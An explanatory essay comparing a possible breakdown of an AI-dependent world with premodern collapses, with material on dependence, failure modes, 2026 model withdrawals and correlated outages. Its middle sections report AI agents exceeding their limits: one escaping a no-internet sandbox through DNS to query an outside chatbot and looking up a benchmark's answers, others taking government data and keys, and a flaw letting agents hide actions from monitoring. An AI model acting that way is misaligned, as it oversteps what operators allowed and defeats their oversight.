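# How the Breakdown of an AI-Dependent World Would Differ from Premodern Collapses

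## Premodern collapses and the comparison with the present

Premodern collapses are episodes before industrialisation in which a society with rulers, officials, towns and long-distance trade lost most of that structure. The best known are the end of the Late Bronze Age kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean, the fall of the Western Roman Empire and the abandonment of the Classic Maya cities. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to use them as a warning about an AI-dependent world, in which food supply, power, finance and health care could not keep up normal output for long without AI systems. How useful the warning is depends on how similar the two are. An AI-dependent world is still a projection from present trends, whereas the collapses left ruins and texts that scholars can study.

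People compared their own times with premodern collapses long before AI. Some early twentieth-century historians read the last years of Rome almost as current affairs. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter argues that the fear of collapse would be less widespread if Western schoolchildren did not all learn about Rome.

### What counts as collapse

Tainter's book also supplied the definition of collapse that much later work starts from: a rapid and significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity. Complexity here means the number of distinct parts and specialised roles in a society, and the arrangements that join them into a working whole. A hunter-gatherer society has a few dozen distinct social roles, while an industrial one may have more than a million.

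An "established" level is one that a society has held for more than a generation or two, so Tainter treats the end of Charlemagne's empire as a failed attempt at empire-building rather than a collapse. "Rapid" means within a few decades, and he calls anything slower weakness and decline. The historian Stephen Davies (2024), however, gives such crises seventy years to two centuries in *From Regions to the World* and prefers the word "decomposition". The signs are much the same from case to case: smaller differences in rank, fewer specialised trades, weaker central control, less monumental building, less writing, less trade, and a smaller territory under any one ruler.

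Popular accounts treat this loss of complexity, the end of a state and the death of a population as the same thing, but they can occur separately. Spain, France and Britain lost world empires while their governments at home carried on. In China, the last Western Zhou king died in battle in 771 BCE and his realm lost its unity, which Tainter does count as a collapse. Yet strong regional states took over, and Confucius and many other classical Chinese thinkers worked during the centuries of war that followed.

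People can also stay in a place after its society has lost its complexity. Tainter writes that those who remain in an old capital typically partition its great rooms into small ones, quarry the monuments for building material and move next door when a building starts to give way. He does consider a marked, rapid fall in population typical of collapse, whether as cause or as consequence. But an empty city does not show how many people died, because people also move away. An argument from "the Roman state ended" to "most people would die" therefore needs separate evidence that the population would fall and that deaths, rather than migration, would account for most of the fall.

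### Three collapses

In the thirteenth century BCE, a group of kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean were in close contact: the Mycenaean palace states of Greece, the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey, Egypt, the Canaanite cities of the Levant and, further east, Babylonia. They made bronze from copper and tin, and some of the tin came from as far away as modern Afghanistan. One ship wrecked at Uluburun, off the Turkish coast, carried cargo from at least seven states. The kingdoms also traded food. *Navigating the precipice* (Galaitsi, Trump et al., 2025) describes how a kingdom with a poor harvest could make up the shortfall through trade, which let populations grow beyond what their own land could feed.

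Then, from about 1200 BCE, city after city fell, in different ways. Enemies seem to have attacked Ugarit, on the Syrian coast. The Hittites abandoned their capital, Hattusa, before it was destroyed. At Hazor in Canaan only the elite quarter burned, which may point to a revolt. Long droughts were cutting harvests across the region at the same time. In Greece the palaces, the writing system and the office of supreme king all disappeared, and people went back to village economies. Tainter gives 320 occupied settlements there in the thirteenth century, 130 in the twelfth and 40 in the eleventh, with estimates of population loss between 75 and 90 per cent. Those figures date from the 1980s, and settlement counts are only a rough guide to population, but a loss near that size would have been a human disaster as well as a political one.

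Much continued nonetheless. Egypt survived, smaller and weaker, and small traders took over some of the exchange that palaces had organised. *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*, a Science News review of a book by the archaeologist Eric Cline, reports that the Phoenicians of the Levantine coast grew during the chaos and that the surviving Greeks slowly rebuilt, drawing on Mycenaean pottery, burial customs and house types. Some scholars have concluded from such continuities that ancient civilisations never really collapse. Cline (2024) disagrees in *Resilience and Rebirth* and argues that the Mycenaeans and the Hittites did collapse, even if vestiges of them remained.

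Rome's collapse took longer. At its height the empire ruled the lands around the Mediterranean and much of north-western Europe. Invasions and plague weakened it from the second century CE, and civil wars nearly broke it up in the third. The emperors Diocletian and Constantine restored order for a time. In 395 the empire split permanently into eastern and western halves. The West then lost province after province to invaders, and its last emperor lost his throne in 476. Britain is the usual example of how severe the collapse could be. Tainter quotes an account from 1937 in which the towns and villas of a peaceful countryside had vanished by about 500, and he opens a chapter with an eighth-century Saxon poem whose author thought giants had built the Roman ruins. But Britain was one province at the edge of the empire. The Latin language and the Christian church outlived the western government,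 and Davies judges that the Roman state in the east was still fairly stable in the 530s.

The Classic Maya built temples, palaces and population centers in the lowland forests of Central America through most of the first millennium CE. Their southern cities began to fail one by one after the mid-eighth century. By about 900, the old political and ceremonial life there had ended, and the region had lost much of its population to death or emigration. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, describes a milder decline in an essay for Aeon. He dates it from 750 to 1050, puts the rise in mortality at 10 to 15 per cent, and notes that other Maya areas flourished and that writing, trade and town life lasted until after the Spanish arrived in the 1500s.

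The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Tainter describes the southern lowlands, which emptied, while Kemp describes Maya civilisation as a whole. A region can lose most of its people with only a moderate rise in the death rate if enough of them move away. According to Davies, a less complex successor society existed in Yucatán, to the north, but the Classic civilisation never revived. A writer can therefore cite the south as a frightening precedent or the north as a comforting one.

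### The Bronze Age analogy as now argued

The Bronze Age suits an argument about AI better than Rome, the usual warning from history, because its kingdoms formed a network. The Spanish essayist Rafael Hernandez de Santiago set out the argument in two linked pieces for Arab News. Bronze Age states depended on copper and tin from elsewhere, he writes, so they built networks of trade and diplomacy to get them. Closer ties between the kingdoms made the whole system more efficient but also gave disruptions more routes to spread. When the networks failed, political, economic and social systems weakened together.

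He sees the same pattern forming around AI. As it moves into finance, health care, logistics, defence and government, it is turning from a tool into infrastructure that other systems depend on. Chips, computing capacity, energy and data take the place of copper and tin, and a few countries and companies control them. A cyberattack might disrupt communications, which might in turn disrupt logistics and energy, and a financial shock might then make everything worse. His second Arab News essay adds the Sea Peoples, raiders described in Egyptian inscriptions whose identity scholars still dispute. He suggests that their modern counterparts are whoever can cross institutional boundaries faster than institutions can respond, which could one day include AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

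Hernandez de Santiago does not want the comparison taken literally. He says that AI will not cause a second Bronze Age collapse, and that people today, unlike those in the Bronze Age, know the story and can prepare. His argument about AI concerns what may happen, and he cites no AI failure that has spread from sector to sector in this way. RealClearHistory's *The Parabolic Collapse Scenario* (2024) also compares the present with the Bronze Age, and describes AI and autonomous systems as technologies that have outpaced society's ability to adapt.

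The Bronze Age half of the comparison is better supported. Galaitsi and colleagues, including Cline, propose that ties between the kingdoms amplified local troubles into a general failure. They rely on a network model that Linkov and colleagues built from the archaeological record for *Are civilizations destined to collapse?* (2024). In that model, losing certain pairs of nodes could set off a cascade of failures. The simulated sequence is historically plausible, but the model doesn't show that events happened this way, and Galaitsi and colleagues call their account a hypothesis. They draw modern parallels with climate change, scarce resources and supply chains, while the essayists extend the comparison to AI.

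### When a difference defeats an analogy

An argument from analogy is an inference that two things alike in known respects also share a further feature that one of them is known to have. Philosophers call the familiar case the source and the case in question the target. Here the source is the Late Bronze Age, the target is an AI-dependent world, and the further feature is failing together. Such an argument can make a conclusion plausible, sometimes only enough to deserve investigation, but it cannot make the conclusion certain.

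The comparison can hold even though an ingot of tin looks nothing like a processor. According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), an analogy requires a matching system of relations, whether or not the things related resemble each other. Counting similarities and differences is also of little help, because a real similarity may have no bearing on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example. Having the same colour relates swans to one another in the same formal way that having the same length relates line segments, but nobody expects line segments of equal length to gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

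The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that a difference defeats an analogy when the target lacks an essential property of the source. Physicists had based their theory of heat conduction on the flow of fluids, for instance, and on her view the comparison became unacceptable once they found that the total amount of heat, unlike that of a fluid, need not stay constant. Her rule is flawed because it does not depend on what the analogy is used to infer. Paul Bartha repaired this in 2010 with two conditions. The source must have a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature being inferred, and there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target. If the target lacks something on which the connection depends, that is a critical disanalogy, and it defeats the argument however many similarities there are.

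Bartha's conditions are useful here because people draw opposite conclusions from the same collapses. Some see a warning that connected systems fail together, while others are reassured because many people survived and new societies grew up afterwards. Tainter, borrowing an idea from the social scientist Herbert Simon, argues that this was possible because complex societies consist partly of smaller units, such as villages, that could once stand alone and may be able to do so again. The two conclusions depend on different connections, so different facts about the present would defeat each one.

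| | The warning | The reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Connected kingdoms failed within decades of one another | Many people lived on, and new states formed |
| Proposed connection | Each kingdom relied on others for metal, food and allies | Villages and neighbouring societies could manage without the fallen state |
| Inference | Connected services in an AI-dependent world could fail together | People would come through a breakdown of that world |
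| What would defeat it | Essential services that can run alone, or replace a failed supplier quickly | Communities that cannot feed themselves, with no working society nearby |

Most Bronze Age people, for example, lived off the land. This does not weaken the warning about networks, but it greatly weakens the reassurance if people today cannot do the same. A difference between past and present can therefore make the outlook better or worse, so saying that the modern world is different does not by itself support either conclusion. The table also shows a weakness in the warning that has nothing to do with AI. Bartha's first condition requires a clear connection in the source case, and for the Bronze Age that connection is still a hypothesis.

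### Why the same shock does different damage

Disaster researchers split risk into three parts. The hazard is the event that can do harm, such as a drought or a power cut. Exposure is the people, goods and services in its path. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard would harm them. Societies differ in exposure and vulnerability, so the same hazard can wreck one and barely affect another.

Kemp's example in Aeon is the July 1977 blackout in New York. Arson and crime surged, 550 police officers were injured, and the police arrested 4,500 looters. Losing electricity in 1877 would probably not have affected most of the city's inhabitants. Exposure explains most of the contrast, since hardly anything in the city ran on electricity in 1877. Vulnerability also contributed, because by 1977 the city was already suffering from that decade's financial downturns, which Kemp blames along with the blackout.

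Minoan Crete, the palace civilisation that came before the Mycenaeans, went through something similar without any change of technology to explain it. Earthquakes destroyed its palaces repeatedly after 2000 BCE, and each time the Minoans rebuilt them more splendidly. After a final round of destruction about 1380 BCE, they left most of the palaces in ruins. In *Theories and Models*, Sabin Roman (2023) argues from cases like this that a shock a society has survived several times cannot by itself explain its collapse. Societies have usually met invasions, disasters and shortages before, and have often responded by becoming more complex, so something must also have changed inside the society to make it fragile. The argument has a limit, since the last shock may have been bigger than the others.

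Davies compares the cold, wet weather that struck Europe in 1315 with the effects of a volcanic eruption in 536, which dimmed the sun for almost two years and lowered global temperature by up to 2.7 degrees Celsius. The weather of 1315 was much less extreme, but it still brought on Europe's worst famine in more than two centuries. By then the population had grown to the limits of its land and grain yields were falling, leaving no slack. The comparison is imperfect, because the 536 eruption, closely followed by more eruptions and a great plague, also began a long crisis for the eastern Roman and Persian empires. It does support the narrower point that an ordinary bad season can do severe damage once a society has used up its reserves.

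The risk to an AI-dependent world depends on how likely AI systems are to fail, what relies on them, and what people could fall back on. Five differences from premodern collapses affect that risk. Past collapses stayed within a region, whereas shared suppliers and software could carry a failure across much of the world. Rome's western provinces and the southern Maya cities had functioning societies beside them, but a worldwide breakdown might leave nobody outside to help. Most premodern people worked the land, while a large part of humanity now eats food that other people grow, process and deliver. Kingdoms and empires collapsed over years or generations, but networked services can stop within hours. Survivors of past collapses could rely on tools that a village could make and mend. After an industrial breakdown, people would inherit far more knowledge and material, but much of it would be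 useless without the industries that produced it.

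## What it means to depend on AI, and how that could fail

People depend on AI when losing it would leave them short of something. A shipping clerk who has a chatbot tidy her emails every day does not depend on it, because without it the emails would still go out, a little less polished. Counting users cannot show whether they depend on AI, because that is determined by what would happen without it.

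### A measure of dependence

One can define an organisation's dependence as the share of its normal output that it would lose if it had to work without AI for a stated time. Suppose a port handles 10,000 containers a day with AI scheduling its cranes and lorries, and 6,000 a day without it. The port loses 4,000 containers out of 10,000, so it is 40 per cent dependent. As a formula:

dependence = 1 − (output without AI ÷ normal output)

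Both outputs cover the same period, and the length of that period affects how much dependence we measure. Suppose the port's staff relearn manual scheduling and reach 9,000 containers a day after the first week. Over four weeks they handle 231,000 containers instead of 280,000, so dependence is only 17.5 per cent. In other cases, the loss may grow with time. An electricity company that relies on AI to choose which transformers to inspect would hardly notice losing it in the first week, but a year of badly chosen inspections might leave the company with far more faults.

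The answer also depends on how much of its AI the port loses. If it loses only its newest model, and an older model manages 9,500 containers a day, the port's dependence on the new model is 5 per cent, but its dependence on AI as a whole is still 40 per cent.

The harm from losing AI also depends on how much the port could handle before it had AI. Suppose human planners used to get 7,000 containers a day through the port, but it could now manage only 6,000 without AI because it has let the planners go and scrapped their software. Of the 4,000 containers a day it would lose, 3,000 are a gain from AI and 1,000 are capacity the port had before AI and gave up. People lived without the 3,000 before and could perhaps do so again, unless they have come to rely on the extra trade as Bronze Age populations came to rely on imported grain. Losing the other 1,000 would leave them worse off than they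 were before AI.

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists path dependence, in which earlier choices make it hard to change course, among the mechanisms that amplify AI's risks. The paper is about environmental harm, but the port has the same problem once its planners have left.

### How much people use AI in 2026

AI is very widely used. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in June that one of them was deployed to hundreds of millions of people (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, could not meet demand in September. It stopped taking new subscribers for one of its most expensive plans because its new model, Astra, was straining its systems (Osmonbekov, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, 2026). OpenAI had expanded its computing capacity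 9.5-fold since 2023.

AI is also moving into services that people cannot easily do without. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and build products on it for finance, health care and the public sector. DXC Technology, another large IT company, plans to integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. Both projects are still plans, and the companies describing them have a commercial interest in them.

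We can also learn very little about dependence from surveys and announcements of AI use. An airline's announcement might read much the same whether it put Claude in its complaints department or in its crew planning. A company whose programmers have AI write most of their code would produce new code more slowly without it, but its existing programs would keep running. A survey would count an electricity company as using AI whether the AI forecast demand, with engineers checking the forecasts, or operated switches directly.

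Spending gives a better clue, because it shows what firms will pay for a particular model. In *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models*, Wright (2026) reports data that the financial technology company Ramp collected from 70,000 businesses. In August, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced publicly available model, brought in just 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue from business customers. The older and cheaper Claude Opus 4.8 brought in far more. Most businesses apparently don't need the best model, at least at that price. But they were still paying for AI, so the data don't show how they would manage without it.

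Some firms clearly depend on AI. Many start-ups sell wrappers, which are products that add an interface and some instructions to a model that another company runs. If these start-ups lose the model and cannot find another, they lose nearly all of their output. According to Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*, 47 per cent of Indian AI start-ups build applications, while 13 per cent build infrastructure. Still, a start-up can depend wholly on AI without anyone else depending on the start-up. For food, power or hospitals, the important measure is how much they could still deliver without AI, which cannot be learned from figures on users, contracts and spending.

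### Four kinds of breakdown

The simplest kind of failure is a stoppage, as when a data centre loses power, a supplier goes bankrupt or a government orders a model offline. Requests to the model return errors, programs that wait for its answers stall, and staff switch to another model or do the work by hand. The failure is obvious at once, and equipment, records and whatever skills the staff have kept remain intact.

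A shared error can go unnoticed for much longer than a stoppage. Suppose hundreds of hospitals use one model to recommend drug doses, and an update makes it misread a certain kidney test. Each hospital sees a few odd cases and puts them down to chance. A doctor who wants a second opinion may get the same mistake from the same model. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that failures may become correlated in this way if essential institutions depend on shared models. The buildings, staff and AI service are intact, but nobody can trust the service's answers, and some patients have already come to harm. Once the hospitals find the error, they have to stop using the model, so they face a stoppage as well.

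AI systems can also keep running and act against their operators' wishes. OpenAI described a small example from 20 September, detailed in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). An AI agent in training had to find information about the writer of a blog post using a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it tried outside search engines, but those requests failed. It guessed that the task came from a public test for AI agents and looked for the answer in that test's data.

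The agent then found that the system that translates website names into network addresses could still reach the internet, and used it to pass questions to an outside chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France came back with the right answer, the agent sent 18 more questions the same way. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Fortune (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI's procedures required staff to pause a run immediately if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

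Other OpenAI agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while collecting information from US government websites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), one group took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Another found developer keys for Department of Education data. The agents do not appear to have disclosed anything secret. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that a system may take steps its operators never wanted, without hating anyone, simply because those steps help it finish a task.

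In this kind of breakdown even the AI is intact, but the operators have lost control of it. They can stop it by switching it off, if they notice in time and the switch works, but then they lose whatever they depend on it for. The managers of the port would have to give up 4,000 containers a day to stop a misbehaving scheduler, so they might well put off the decision.

The slowest kind of failure is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to direct their own institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without hostile AI or any single large advance in AI capabilities. Every step may look sensible to those who take it. A tax office might let AI draft its decisions because that is quicker, and after some years of approving drafts, none of its officials could write one. Firms meanwhile replace employees with AI because their competitors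 do. Governments and firms listen to people partly because they need people's work and taxes. As AI does more of the work, that need shrinks, and people have less leverage to change course.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar process with a more material outcome, in which wide use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford what they need to survive. A series of smaller disruptions might also gradually weaken a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe.

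Handing work to AI does not by itself disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss would be permanent only if no realistic way back remained. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, on the grounds that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment or political unrest could delay the building of AI itself, and the process might stall while people could still reverse it.

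The argument for gradual disempowerment rests on current trends and incentives, and nobody has observed the process run its course. It also compares poorly with premodern collapses, because farms, power stations and hospitals could all run well throughout, and people might even grow richer. A society largely run by AI could be more complex than any before it, whereas collapse in Tainter's sense is a loss of complexity. Rome and the Maya cities therefore offer little guidance on gradual disempowerment and are more useful for understanding failures that interrupt the supply of what people need.

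### Losing AI and losing electricity

Losing AI does not by itself destroy a power station, a tractor or a fertiliser plant, though it may leave them slower, less efficient or short of people who know how to run them. Losing electricity is far worse because it stops water pumps, refrigerators, fuel pumps and factories, as well as AI once any backup power has run out. AI also needs a great deal of electricity. Schön and colleagues cite an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that data centres worldwide, which needed about 60 gigawatts in 2023, could need between 171 and 219 gigawatts by 2030, with AI accounting for some 70 per cent of capacity.

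The dependence therefore runs mostly in one direction, which limits what writers can borrow from research on other disasters. Studies of how far harvests would fall if industry stopped assume that the power supply is already lost, so they apply to an AI failure only if it also takes down the electricity grid.

Grid operators could come to rely on AI to match supply to demand minute by minute, and have too few trained people to take over when it stopped. An AI system that controlled switches could also issue commands that damaged equipment, either because of a shared error or because it acted against its operators' wishes. Large transformers take a long time to replace, so that damage would outlast the AI fault. Each possibility needs its own evidence. A writer has to show that AI controls the equipment, that protective devices and engineers would fail to stop a bad command, and that the damage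 would spread faster than crews could repair it, none of which follows from the wide use of chatbots.

### Two withdrawals in 2026

In 2026, a government order and a company's safety decision each took advanced AI models away from people who were using them. Both were small tests of dependence on AI, and the government order came as a surprise.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. At 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. The company disputed that the jailbreak was serious, but it complied by cutting off Fable 5 and a more restricted model, Mythos 5, for every customer. *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, in Business Standard,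 quotes the head of an Indian software security company as saying that the technology "was revoked inside ninety minutes".

The other Claude models kept working, which reduced the disruption considerably. The Estonian site am.ee reports in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) that sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, while new ones opened on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8. Software that called Fable 5 directly stopped getting answers until its developers switched it to another model.

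Users lost time and money and had to change their plans. Suvrankar Datta, who leads a health-care AI laboratory at Ashoka University in India, was about to test Fable 5 on medical questions. "Everything stopped," he told Mint, and his team went back to Opus 4.8. The founder of a legal software company feared that American rivals would get the better model back before he did. Astroyogi already divided its tasks among different suppliers and switched between them. Some customers had upgraded their subscriptions just to use Fable 5. Anthropic offered partial refunds, but VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* found American users still waiting for their money. Europeans did better because EU law lets them cancel a digital service within 14 days.

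Governments took the episode more seriously than these losses might suggest. In *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, Martindale (2026) describes alarm among European and Canadian leaders that a decision in Washington could cut off their projects.

The US lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day, 19 days after the order. IBTimes UK reported in *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* that Anthropic had added a filter that could block harmless coding requests, and that it capped subscribers' use for a week. The testing group BridgeMind said the model's score for fixing faulty code had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9, partly because the filter kept handing tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently confirmed those scores. If they are roughly right, some users got back a service that was much worse at their work, and counting only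 the days offline would miss that loss.

In terms of the port example, the suspension tested dependence on one new model, with an older one ready to take over. Users had also had almost no time to give up their old ways of working. One Indian founder called it a blessing that the ban came after only three days, because in a month people would have built workflows, teams and budgets around the model. The episode is good evidence that users can cope with losing a model they have just started to use, but weak evidence about a hospital or a grid operator that has run on AI for ten years.

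OpenAI's September pause was a response to the agent that got onto the internet. The company stopped that training run, then all other training and testing of its most capable models. It also stopped using those models for tasks in which they operate other software. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's announcement that training and "internal inference" resumed on 1 October. Inference means running a trained model, so "internal" suggests that the pause affected OpenAI's own staff and that customers kept their service.

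The staff lost research time. OpenAI had imposed a similar halt on its research computers in July, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It wrote in August that raising its security standards had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research". During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, and repaired the weaknesses they found. It could evidently manage without its best models for other work for 11 days. But the length of a pause does not show how much output was lost, and a laboratory can postpone experiments far more easily than a hospital can postpone emergency care.

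### Would it only be a costly outage?

These episodes support the view that a failure of AI would be expensive and unpleasant but would end much as other outages do. The case for this view is strong. People produced food, generated electricity and ran hospitals before chatbots existed, and most of the people who did that work are still alive. The machines they used would still be there if a model went offline. Customers can often switch suppliers within a day, and some models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, are free to download, so a firm can run them on its own computers, where no supplier can turn them off. Ramp's data suggest that many businesses would hardly miss the most advanced models. Even after a very bad failure, people would be spread across the world in different circumstances and able to adapt, which is why Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence of severe disruption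 is not yet evidence of extinction or permanent collapse.

On this view, losing AI would cause some bad weeks. Start-ups would close, deliveries would run late and some patients might die because they weren't diagnosed in time. Then people would turn to older methods and other suppliers. This is a more plausible forecast of a stoppage in 2026 than a comparison with the end of the Bronze Age.

It is less secure as a forecast for an AI-dependent world, because it relies on fallbacks that cost money to keep. Until a failure comes, a port that pays planners to stand by has higher costs than a rival that does not. If every port lets its planners go, the fact that people once managed without AI offers little reassurance. Switching suppliers also requires spare capacity. When OpenAI turned away new subscribers in September, it was struggling to meet growing demand, and a rival's stranded customers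 would have made the shortage worse. A substitute also doesn't help if it fails for the same reason as the original.

The deflationary view also fits a stoppage best, because the trouble is obvious and the remedy is to restore the service. An undetected shared error could do harm for months before anyone thought to switch anything off. Agents that act against their operators' wishes may also be hard to detect. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

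Operators could measure the size of the fallback. A port, a hospital or a grid operator could plan a day without AI, with engineers ready to step in, and record how much it still delivered. If it repeated the exercise every year, it would also find out whether its staff were forgetting how to work without AI.

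## How far a failure spreads

The harm from a breakdown depends partly on how many systems fail at the same time. A port that loses its AI can send ships to the next port along the coast, unless that port has lost its AI too. Premodern collapses were terrible for the people who lived through them, but their reach was limited. Davies notes that the end of the Classic Maya cities had no effect on the rest of the planet.

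### Separate crises at the same time

Davies argues that no premodern crisis could be global because the world did not yet form one system. He uses the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein's term "world economy" for an area whose parts share a single division of labour through trade and movements of money and workers. Several world economies, such as the Roman Mediterranean and China, used to exist side by side with little contact between them. Chinese farmers did not need Roman customers, so they could carry on when Rome was in trouble.

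Even so, several civilisations sometimes fell into crisis together. Rome suffered civil war, inflation and invasion between 235 and 284 CE. Its rival, the Parthian Empire, had fallen in 224. The Han dynasty in China had fallen in 220, leaving three kingdoms, and the Kushan Empire in India and Central Asia broke up at about the same time. In the fourteenth century, the Black Death killed about 40 per cent of Europeans in four years. China also had plague, along with failing agriculture and hyperinflation, and its Mongol rulers lost power in 1368. The historian Geoffrey Parker argues that the seventeenth century had a "General Crisis", in which a long cold spell helped cause revolts and political breakdown from Europe to China.

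Davies accepts that these crises had common causes in climate and disease, but he denies that they were global. Rome and Han China both suffered, but neither made the other's troubles much worse. The third-century damage was worst in Rome's western provinces, less severe in the eastern provinces and Iran, and milder still in China.

Davies thinks the first truly global crisis was the period of world wars and depression from 1914 to 1945. The seventeenth century is the hardest case for him, because ships already carried silver, sugar and furs around the globe, and economic trouble spread with them. He replies that trade had widened to cover more of the world but had not yet deepened, meaning that the share of people's production and consumption that depended on it had not grown. A region can lose its long-distance trade and live much as before if that trade accounts for 5 per cent of what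 it makes and uses, but not if it accounts for 60 per cent. Davies thinks the world became deeply integrated only in the nineteenth century.

His own essay includes an exception. Smallpox and measles reached the Mississippian societies of North America before European settlers did and helped to destroy them, even though those societies shared no economy with Europe. Weak trade can keep an economic slump from spreading, but it is poor protection against something that copies itself from one victim to the next. Faulty software is closer to smallpox than to a slump, because a company can copy it to millions of computers before anyone notices the fault.

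### One fault in many places

In engineering, a common-mode failure occurs when several systems fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. Drought could make Bronze Age kingdoms fail together by ruining harvests in all of them. But no one person could have disabled granaries in both the Hittite kingdom and Egypt at the same time.

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its security software, and Windows computers that installed it crashed and could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines still cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, because CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that other people rely on.

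Shared causes also make calculations about backup suppliers unreliable. Suppose three AI providers each have a 1 per cent chance of a long outage in any year. If the outages are independent, the chance that all three providers have one in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The chance that all three outages overlap is smaller still.

Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's outages come from a cause that stops all three, such as a fault in software they all use. That shared cause has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring each year. The chance of losing all three is therefore about one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than before, although each provider is exactly as reliable as it was. If *p* is each provider's yearly chance of an outage, β the share of outages with a common cause and *n* the number of providers, then:

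chance of losing all of them ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

| Providers | Chance of losing all in one year, if independent | If a tenth of outages share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a second provider greatly reduces the risk in both columns. Adding more brings almost no further benefit unless the new providers avoid the shared cause, but halving β would roughly halve the risk.

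The figure of one tenth is invented, and the true one would be hard to measure because long outages of several AI providers are rare. But many things could cause several providers to fail together. Many companies rent their computing from the same few suppliers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft hold nearly two-thirds of the world cloud computing market, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2025* (2025). A government order could also stop every provider in one country, as a US government order in June stopped two of Anthropic's models. Schön and colleagues also point to the small number of models and datasets that dominate AI.

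Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes even when all of them are running normally. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four options and two models pick among the three wrong ones at random, they should agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

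Some of that agreement may come from the questions, since a plausible wrong answer can mislead any test-taker. Answering test questions is also very different from setting drug doses or managing power flows. Still, the result suggests that having one company's model check another's is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A hospital that did this would catch fewer errors than it expected, and it might catch even fewer as the models improved.

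### Failures that travel

In a cascade, one system fails because it needs another that has already failed, even if the two have no part in common. On 20 October 2026, a power problem at one Google data centre in London disrupted 38 cloud services. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that customers of the bank Revolut across Europe then had trouble with card payments and transfers. That May, Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other firms' software, and IncidentHub (2026) says this made almost everything on Railway unavailable.

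AWS had a much larger failure in October 2025. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, traces it to a race condition, a fault that appears when two processes happen to run in the wrong order. It occurred in AWS's system for looking up network addresses in one region, us-east-1 in Virginia. So many services relied on that region that a good part of the internet went down too.

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 combined a common-mode failure with a cascade. Exame's *Por que o Outlook caiu?* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation. In July, Microsoft had begun installing a fix on its gateway servers, which pass users' connections on to email and other office services. The fix had a defect that could freeze a server under certain loads. Microsoft took the precaution of installing the fix in stages, but it saw no trouble for more than three months, and by then the defect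 was in gateways all over the world.

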